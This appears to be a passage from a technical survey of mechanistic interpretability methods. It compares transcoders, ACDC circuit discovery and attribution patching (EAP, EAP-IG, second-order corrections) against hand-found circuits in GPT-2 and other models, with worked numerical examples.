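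Researchers trained new MLPs to imitate a 10,240-neuron layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted how many of the original neurons had a close match in each copy.

| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons matched | Most that could be matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The smallest copy still explained 85% of the variance in the layer's output, even though it had almost none of the layer's neurons. So accurate reconstruction is again weak evidence that a copy uses the same mechanism as the layer.

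This doesn't prove that latents without a matching neuron are false. A layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, so comparing Jacobians favours latents that copy neurons. Olah's argument about superposition also implies that a correct description might not match the Jacobian exactly. Some unmatched latents are clearly useful to a reader. Transcoders had a latent for a specific two-word phrase about three quarters of the time, but there was almost never a single neuron for one. In one case, latents for the word "red" combined two to four neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski are themselves unsure how far the model represents such concepts.

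Arithmetic provides a more direct test, because the neurons involved are known. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose outputs follow Fourier periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three public or newly trained transcoders for latents that write to the same part of the activations as these neurons, and found latents with the same periods. In the transcoder with 131,072 latents, 87 qualified, and 63 of those closely matched one of the known neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the neurons themselves, which lowered it to 23.6%.

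This is one of the few cases in which a sparse dictionary has recovered known Fourier structure that also affects the answers. However, the researchers selected latents by comparing them with a subspace they already knew, so the result doesn't show that someone without that knowledge would have found the mechanism. They regard the 24 less closely matched latents as artefacts, because removing only those had no noticeable effect. But removing only the other 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the 24 seem to matter when the others are removed.

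### Transcoder accounts of greater-than

Two groups have applied transcoders to a GPT-2 Small task that people had already analysed by hand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) report in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, where MLPs 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the possible years. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons together roughly produce the right pattern.

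Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder. Their method assigned this layer a large role and traced its input mainly to one attention head in layer 9. Both findings agree with the account researchers had worked out by hand. The transcoder's weights also showed what the layer responds to. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens with the strongest fixed connections to its most relevant latents, although they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

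The transcoder gave a new, simple description of the layer, in which a small set of latents respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the probability of later years. Each latent, like a neuron, can only scale a fixed pattern, but a few latents for different ranges can add up to an approximate greater-than. When fewer than 24 units were kept in the layer, latents gave better results than neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much their activations varied across prompts. Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer, as Hanna and colleagues had done, might have made the neurons look better.

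The 24th latent sharply reduced performance. It raised all years about equally, and removing it by hand improved the transcoder's performance but didn't recover the model's full performance. The analysis also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that a head passes on the start year but not why the head attends to it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder with nearly 590,000 latents, about 79 of them active at a time. The researchers built a circuit for one sentence with the start year 1711 and tested its most influential latents on other start years. The most influential group favored large numbers, which broadly agrees with the account of the mechanism found by hand. One latent activated before the larger years in lists of dates, including a year in Roman numerals.

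However, its effect on the answer barely depended on the start year. It raised the probability of 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent affected the answer only for start years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11. One latent did the opposite of the task, favouring small numbers after small start years.

The CLT's latents also showed patterns that Hanna and colleagues had not reported. One latent favoured even years after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Another favoured multiples of five, and a third often favoured years ending in 2 after a start year ending in 1. These patterns may reflect real influences on which valid year GPT-2 predicts, which Hanna and colleagues had no reason to isolate. Goodfire did not test them by intervening in GPT-2, so they could also be artifacts of the CLT.

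The narrow latents look like entries in a lookup table, which training for sparsity encourages. But choosing latents from one sentence also favours those specific to that sentence's start year, as Goodfire acknowledges. Averaging over many sentences might give a clearer picture. Hanna and colleagues also did not rule out a lookup table in GPT-2 itself, leaving open whether its MLPs have memorised which years follow which.

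Both analyses leave out part of the hand-found account. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 8 acts mostly through the MLPs after it, and that MLPs 9 to 11 build up the comparison in steps. Dunefsky and colleagues studied only MLP 10 closely. Goodfire summed everything a CLT latent writes from its own layer onwards, so a contribution that passes through several MLPs in GPT-2 can appear as a single direct effect. Comparing the CLT's account with per-layer transcoders for MLPs 8 to 11, and cutting the connections between those MLPs in GPT-2 itself, would show whether the CLT has skipped these steps.

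## Automated circuit discovery on circuits first found by hand

Automated circuit discovery searches a network's own connections, whereas transcoders replace part of the network before anyone traces a circuit through it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known search method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested it mainly on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand.

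### The three reference circuits

The largest circuit completes the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it backwards from the logits and sorted 26 of the model's 144 attention heads into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass this on to the name-mover heads and steer them away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

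Two of the other classes make the circuit hard to recover. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer. Backup name movers take over the copying when the regular ones fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%.

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small has seven attention heads and MLPs 8 to 11. When Hanna and colleagues patched everything outside the circuit, it kept 89.5% of the model's performance.

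The last circuit is from a four-layer model without MLPs that completes Python docstrings. A docstring describes a function's arguments one per line, in the order the function lists them. The model has to look in the function's definition for the last argument described and predict the one that follows it. The circuit found by hand has eight attention heads.

### How ACDC works

ACDC starts from a graph of the network. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what information it moves from them, so the graph can give each head three separate inputs. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one, for a total of 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small.

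The researcher supplies prompts for the task, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. For IOI, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so they have no correct answer. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store what every edge carries.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one node at a time. At each node, go through the incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
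3. Replace what the edge carries with its stored corrupted value, and leave all previously removed edges corrupted as well. Measure how far the output has moved from that of the full network.
4. If this distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Stop when every edge has had its turn.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full network's predictions p and the circuit's predictions q:

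D = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y, and D is zero when the two sets of predictions agree.

The following example uses invented numbers. A network has an input, two heads A and B in the same layer, and an output. Both heads copy the correct name, and either one is enough. The threshold is 0.10.

| Edge tested | D before | D with the edge patched | Increase | Result |
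|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Removed |
| A → output | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Kept |
| Input → output | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Removed |
| Input → B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Removed |
| Input → A | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Kept |

Suppose components A and B do the same job in a network, and ACDC tests B first. It returns the path from the input through A to the output. This circuit reproduces the network's behaviour well but omits B. If ACDC had tested A first, it would have removed A and kept B.

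Conmy and colleagues confirmed this weakness on a tiny transformer, where ACDC found only one of two heads that could each trigger the output on its own. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small raise the same problem, because removing one changes little while the regular name movers remain. The order of the tests also mattered on a task where a small model continues repeated phrases. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the order significantly affects ACDC's performance.

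The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.10, ACDC would accept fifty removals that each add 0.02, bringing the divergence to 1.0.

### What ACDC recovered

In its best-known result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for the greater-than task. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so precision was 100% but recall was only 26%.

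For IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 took eight minutes on one GPU and found nine heads, all among the 26 in the reference. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether these nine included previous-token heads, one of the smaller classes, but they clearly included no negative name movers. Lowering τ to about 0.004 added the negative name movers, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and gained several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

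The docstring results show most clearly how the choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between circuit size and performance. A positive logit gap in the table means that the circuit gives the correct argument name a higher logit than the incorrect ones.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
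| ACDC, τ = 0.067, searching by logit gap | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-found one, and Conmy and colleagues count this as a successful recovery. Yet on average, both circuits score a wrong name above the correct one. The resemblance is good evidence that ACDC and the human analysts found the same main connections, but those connections alone can't do the task under this kind of patching.

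Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for circuit discovery. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a number between 0 and 1 for each component, balancing accurate predictions against a small circuit, and then rounds each number to 0 or 1. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table gives each method's AUROC for recovering the hand-found edges.

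| Task | Search measure and patch | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL, corrupted prompts | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IOI | Task score, corrupted prompts | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| IOI | KL, zeros | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Greater-than | KL, corrupted prompts | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Task score, corrupted prompts | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Greater-than | KL, zeros | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
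| Docstring | KL, corrupted prompts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Docstring | Task score, corrupted prompts | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Docstring | KL, zeros | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks when the search uses KL divergence and corrupted prompts, but not on IOI or greater-than when it uses the task's own score. The 68-edge run used the greater-than task score, for which ACDC's AUROC was only 0.46. Conmy and colleagues drew the ROC curves pessimistically between the thresholds they tried, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't have to mean worse than chance. Still, ACDC looked much better at the one well-chosen threshold used for that run than across the whole range.

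Using the task score to guide the search is a problem because a circuit can score higher than the full model. Negative name mover heads lower the IOI score, so removing them looks like an improvement, and searches that used the logit gap did not recover these heads at any threshold. Some circuits reached logit gaps above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence, by contrast, penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as for being wrong.

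The comparison by edges also favours ACDC, because subnetwork probing and head importance scoring select components and then count every edge between them. When Conmy and colleagues scored components instead, ACDC still led on all three tasks with KL divergence and corrupted prompts. As a control, they scrambled a network's weights so that it could no longer do its task. The other two methods could still find subgraphs that moved the scrambled network's output towards the original's, especially with zero patching, while ACDC was less prone to this.

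ACDC's main practical drawback is that it is slow, because it tests every edge in turn. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that ACDC often took hours and had no better AUROC than faster methods. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), edge attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients, beat ACDC on two of the three circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes other methods that learn a mask for all the edges together, so they don't have to test edges in a fixed order.

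### An incomplete answer key

All these scores depend on the hand-found circuits being correct, but Wang and colleagues showed that theirs was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model matched when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, the logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, compared with a gap of 3.56 in the intact model. They also left the MLPs largely unexamined, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

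The edges in the answer key are even less certain. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues turned these into 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next and adding all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. For greater-than, they left out most of the early connections to the heads' queries, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit. Nobody had tested all these edges one by one, so a method can lose points for omitting an edge that is in the key only by convention.

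ACDC also returned components that were not in the circuits found by hand. In the docstring model, it included a head missing from the original eight-head circuit. The human analysts had separately found that adding this head improved their circuit, so it probably belonged there. There is no such evidence for the additional heads in the 443-edge IOI circuit, which may contribute to the answer or only compensate for damage caused by earlier removals.

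ACDC left out two first-layer heads that the analysts had included in the docstring circuit, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports that its method omitted the same two. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these heads are irrelevant on the docstring prompts, but a more careful reading is that patching can't detect them. If a head supplies information that is the same in every docstring prompt, such as where the lines are, replacing its output with its output from another docstring prompt changes nothing.

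### Faithfulness depends on how one patches

When researchers have no reliable reference circuit to compare against, they often measure faithfulness instead. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this score also depends on choices that are easy to overlook. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had patched in exactly the same way.

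Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit gap when they replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts with unrelated names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different patching methods. When they patched edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. Other combinations of methods gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Patching at every position lowered the score, as did using activations from single prompts instead of averages.

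The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model has logit gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. A prompt's percentage can be very large if the model's gap is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. Geng and colleagues also cite a study that searched for and found inputs on which published circuits diverge from their models.

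These differences arise partly because each kind of patch removes different information. Patching with zeros removes everything a component contributes, while patching with an activation from a similar prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. An IOI circuit that still works when the rest of the model is zeroed must therefore include the components that lead the model to predict a name, but if the patches come from other IOI prompts, the circuit only has to choose between the names.

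Miller and colleagues showed that which edges a circuit needs depends on what replaces the values of the removed edges. They used a network compiled with Tracr, where the program is known. The network calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge from the input to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs this edge when removed edges are set to zero but not when they take values from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit, and ACDC had scored a perfect 1.00 with zeros but only 0.68 with corrupted inputs. Once Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the type of replacement, and adapted the two rival methods to select edges, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The mismatched reference may not fully explain the original low score, because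 Conmy and colleagues report randomising the position signals in their corrupted inputs, which should have made the edge matter.

Even when a network's program is known, which circuit counts as correct depends on the patch, meaning the values that replace activations outside the circuit. Researchers have not agreed on a standard patch, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses zeros by default, unlike ACDC.

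### Edge pruning on the addition network

The transformer that adds modulo 113 is a less than ideal test for ACDC because its wiring is almost trivial, even though its algorithm is better understood than those of any of these language models. The predictions below follow from the network's equations and from the tests by Nanda and colleagues, not from a run of ACDC.

With the embedding, four heads, one MLP and the output as nodes, the graph has 15 edges.

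| Edges | Number | Expected result with patches from other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding → heads | 4 | Kept |
| Heads → MLP | 4 | Kept, unless some head matters little |
| MLP → output | 1 | Kept |
| Heads → output | 4 | Removed |
| Embedding → MLP | 1 | Removed |
| Embedding → output | 1 | Removed |

The network computes its answer at the equals sign, where the embedding is the same for every sum, so patching the last two edges in the table would change nothing. When Nanda and colleagues set the direct route around the MLP to zero, the accuracy did not change and the loss stayed below 0.000001, so the edges from the heads to the output should be removed too. The nine remaining edges correctly show that the numbers pass through the heads and the MLP, but a network that had memorised every sum could have the same nine edges.

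The edges reveal nothing about the frequencies because each edge from the embedding carries all of them at once. For the number a, the edge carries approximately

x(a) = Σ [cos(w_k a) · u_k + sin(w_k a) · v_k]

The sum runs over the five key frequencies, and the vectors u_k and v_k are the directions that encode the cosine and sine for each frequency. Removing the edge replaces x(a) with x(a′) for some other number a′. Since 113 is prime, a′ lies at a different point from a on all five circles, so all five frequencies change together. No choice of edges can therefore remove frequency 14 and keep frequency 35, but Nanda and colleagues could do this easily once they knew the directions.

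Two of the heads are partial exceptions, because each appears to multiply at one particular frequency, so its edge to the MLP may matter mostly for that frequency. ACDC could identify the edge as important, but not the frequency responsible.

Choosing the corrupted inputs carefully could partly separate the frequencies. If a′ is a + 8, the point moves by only 3 degrees at frequency 14 and 10 degrees at frequency 42, but by 172 degrees at frequency 35 and 115 degrees at frequency 52. The patch would then mainly test frequencies 35 and 52. But a researcher would have to know the frequencies already to choose the shift.

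Counting the possible results leads to the same conclusion. A graph with 15 edges has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, subgraphs, but there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five key frequencies out of 56. There are far too few subgraphs to represent every choice, even if each stood for a different one. However, with so few subgraphs, a researcher could test them all in about as many patching runs as ACDC needs for a single pass through GPT-2 Small, and the result would then not depend on the order of the tests.

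*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) offers some experimental support from small transformers that grok. It traced effects along paths through the networks and found that attention was already the leading component when the networks had only memorised their training data. Generalisation changed the Fourier code within this circuit but did not move the computation to a different module. A method that reports only how components are connected could easily miss such a change.

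### Clock and Pizza as graphs

The 15-edge graph would probably look the same for a Clock network and a Pizza network, since both send the embedded numbers through the heads to the MLP. The graphs can differ if they separate each head's queries, keys and values, which gives 23 edges. The queries come from the equals sign, so patching them changes nothing in either network. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, attention is constant, so patching the keys changes nothing either. In the Clock account, the heads multiply through attention weights that depend on the numbers, so the four edges into the keys should matter in a Clock network.

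Finding those edges would not be enough to identify the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mix learned and constant attention in different proportions, and found that Pizza dominates when the share of learned attention is low. In such a network, the keys can affect the output even though the algorithm is Pizza. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the published Clock network, its neurons receive Pizza-like inputs even though its attention is learned.

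Zhong and colleagues separated the two algorithms by measuring how the output varies with the input numbers, which an edge list doesn't include. They compared how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should match, whereas in a Clock network the response to a depends on b. The average similarity was 99% in their Pizza network and 33% in their Clock network. They also measured how strongly the correct logit depends on a − b, a dependence that the Pizza formula predicts.

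They also tested changes to the embedding itself. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly and failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%. All these circles share the same edges, so ACDC could not run this test either.

### The size of the units

The same limit applies to every method that returns a subset of a graph. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which researchers choose a behaviour, decide what counts as a component, and then search for a circuit. The search can return any combination of the chosen components, but it cannot divide a component into smaller parts.

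Separating token positions matters in language models too. One head in the docstring circuit does different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues' graph combined all the positions, so ACDC could find the head but not separate its jobs. They separated some positions when they used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small chooses "he" or "she" after sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". In the resulting circuit, much of the information about gender passes through the word "is", which a graph without positions could not have shown.

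Treating the neurons of the addition network as separate nodes would help in a similar way, because most neurons respond to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues assigned 44 of them to frequency 14, for example. The graph would grow from 15 edges to 3,081. But ACDC would return these neurons in an unlabelled list, mixed with those for the other frequencies. It might also remove many of them, because neurons with the same function can often replace one another, and the effect of removing any one would then stay below the threshold.

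Smaller units work best when they match the network's variables. On Tracr networks, neuron-level ACDC kept only nodes that the program uses. In the addition network, the variables are planes that each involve many coordinates of the embedding. With one node per plane, ACDC could remove frequencies one at a time, but someone would first have to find the planes.

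## Attribution patching and the error of its linear approximation

ACDC runs the network separately for each edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, uses a single set of gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. It is far faster, but some of its estimates are badly wrong.

### From patches to gradients

Suppose an edge carries the activation e on a clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one. Activation patching puts e′ in place of e and measures the change in a score M, such as the gap between the logits of two names. If M changed along a straight line as e moved towards e′, its slope at e would be enough to predict the result. A first-order Taylor expansion makes exactly this assumption:

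M(e′) − M(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇M(e)

The gradient ∇M(e) lists how fast M changes with each coordinate of e. One run on the clean prompt gives e for every edge, and one run on the corrupted prompt gives e′. A single backward pass then gives all the gradients.

One backward pass is enough even though a network has many more edges than components. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* explains, a component's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so a small change to any of those edges has the same effect as that change to the input. All edges into a component v therefore share one gradient, ∇ᵥM. If z_u is the output of an earlier component u, the edge between them has the score

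score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇ᵥM

For example, if u's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient at v's input is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.5. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this score for every edge, averages it over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

The linear approximation can be inaccurate when a function levels off. Let M = tanh(a), which flattens out near 1 and −1. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M by 0.995, but the slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimated drop is 0.03. If the prompts are swapped, patching raises M by 0.995, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated rise is 3. With a ReLU, the estimate can be exactly zero even though patching changes the output. If the input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, patching raises the output by 2, but the slope at −1 is 0.

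### Good rankings from poor estimates

EAP beat ACDC on two of the three hand-found circuits. On the third, ACDC guided by KL divergence had the larger area under the ROC curve. Only six edges outside the hand-found IOI circuit had EAP scores beyond ±0.25.

On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* also compared the attribution scores with the true patching effects. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and the paper infers that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this, because the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the standard deviations are almost equal, and scatter alone would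 produce a slope of about 0.5.

Individual edges provide better evidence of overestimation. For the edge with the most extreme score, the researchers gradually moved the activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The logit gap rose and then flattened, so the initial slope predicted too large an increase. The other outliers they traced behaved the same way, and all of these edges came from the embedding. The model does not normally receive a blend of two embeddings as input, which may explain the curve. In other networks, as described below, large underestimates also occur.

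A method can rank edges well despite such errors because ranking doesn't require accurate estimates. Suppose four edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.03 and 0.01, and estimates of 0.4, 1.5, 0.05 and 0.02. The estimates are poor and the top two are in the wrong order, but any threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 selects the right pair. Most edges in a language model have almost no effect on a given task, so it is often easy to separate them from the few important ones. The ROC test also compares the scores with a circuit found by hand, not with the patching effects.

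*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the estimates with larger errors ranked attention heads more accurately. The paper measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It also measured the Kendall correlation between the estimated and true rankings of all heads, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52% and the correlation was 0.72. On the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-410M, the error was only 22%, but the correlation was 0.35.

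EAP also can't use KL divergence, the measure that gave ACDC its best results. Before any patch, the divergence from the clean run is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP therefore relies on task scores such as the logit gap. Using the logit gap led ACDC to miss the negative name movers, but EAP avoids this problem by ranking edges by absolute value, so harmful contributions count as much as helpful ones of the same size.

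### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tried to solve the problem of flat slopes by measuring the gradient at several points. They adapted integrated gradients, an older method for attributing a network's answer to its inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′, and averages the gradients over m blends:

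score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. They used m = 5, which takes about five times as long, although three steps already worked well. Using more than one step also makes KL divergence usable, because its slope is non-zero at blended inputs.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six GPT-2 Small tasks tested. The gain in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task, and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. The largest difference was on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low. Many of the heads it selected therefore had no connection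 back to the input, and removing them left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

Results on the known circuits are more mixed. EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP on the greater-than circuit, for both components and edges. For IOI, the two methods recovered edges about equally well. When both used the logit gap, their IOI circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The linear approximation therefore still seems to reduce faithfulness on this task.

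A circuit found by EAP could overlap heavily with a known circuit and still fail to fully reproduce the model's behavior. This can happen when the circuit lacks one connection that the rest depend on. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found IOI components had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding greater-than circuit reached 51%. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness separately from overlap.

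Surprisingly, EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP without estimating the true effects much more accurately overall. Its total error was usually smaller, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves, and its ranking of all edges was further from the true one than EAP's. It did better mainly among the 50 or so most important edges, and its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task.

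More steps need not make EAP-IG's estimates exact. Let M = a × b, with both variables equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone changes M by −1. The ordinary gradient at the clean prompt gives this value exactly, because the slope with respect to a is b, which is 1. EAP-IG interpolates the whole input, so b shrinks along with a. As the number of steps grows, the average of b along the path approaches ½ and the score for a approaches −½. The scores for a and b then sum to −1, the change from patching both variables. EAP-IG's score therefore does not estimate the effect of patching one edge, though it may suit circuit discovery, since a faithfulness test also corrupts many edges at once.

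Another remedy is to filter the edges with EAP and then run ACDC on those that remain. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports that this combination recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone. If EAP cut GPT-2 Small's edges to 1,000, ACDC would need about 1,000 tests instead of more than 32,000. ACDC's exact tests can remove an edge that EAP overestimated, but they can't restore one that EAP wrongly scored near zero.

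None of these methods is reliable on every task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in code, for example by adding three closing parentheses to "print(str(str(454". In preliminary runs, edge attribution patching and similar approximations found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so the researchers patched attention heads exactly and kept all the MLPs. They give no figures for the failed runs, which makes the cause hard to identify.

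Their measure of importance may have contributed, if they also used it in those runs. Part of it divides the drop in the correct token's probability by the probability after patching. If a patch lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.1, this part equals 8, but a linear approximation at 0.9 gives only 0.89. The task may also be difficult for any method that looks for a small circuit. Rai and colleagues found that the models combine many unreliable components, most of which promote wrong numbers of parentheses as well as the right one.

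### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang start from the next term in the Taylor expansion. For a patch that changes an activation a by δ,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of rates at which the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. H would be enormous, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, which comes from differentiating the gradient along δ.

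The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component, but some earlier fixes considered only the component's own nonlinearity. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

A second-order correction can also be inaccurate if the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K smaller steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each. In theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of K. In the one-variable tanh example, integrated gradients instead averages the slopes between the two values of a.

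| Method | Clean 3, corrupted 0 | Clean 0, corrupted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.995 | 0.995 |
| Attribution patching | −0.03 | 3.00 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | −0.70 | 1.29 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.12 | 3.00 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | −0.98 | 1.02 |

A single second-order correction is zero here because the tanh curve has no curvature at 0, so the estimate remains three times too large.

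The same problem affects the reliability score that Zhang and Wang propose, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They suggest distrusting the estimates for components that score above about 0.3. The first tanh case scores 3 and is flagged, but the second scores 0 and is not. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

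The table below gives their errors for the five most important attention heads, as defined earlier. Unlike EAP-IG, integrated gradients here follows the path of one head's patch at a time, so it would approach the exact effect with enough steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
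| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |

Five steps of the correction reduced the error in every row, but one step more than doubled it for IOI in Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large. In Gemma-2-2B, one step typically reduced the error by 90% across all heads, but by only 17% for the five most important heads on factual prompts.

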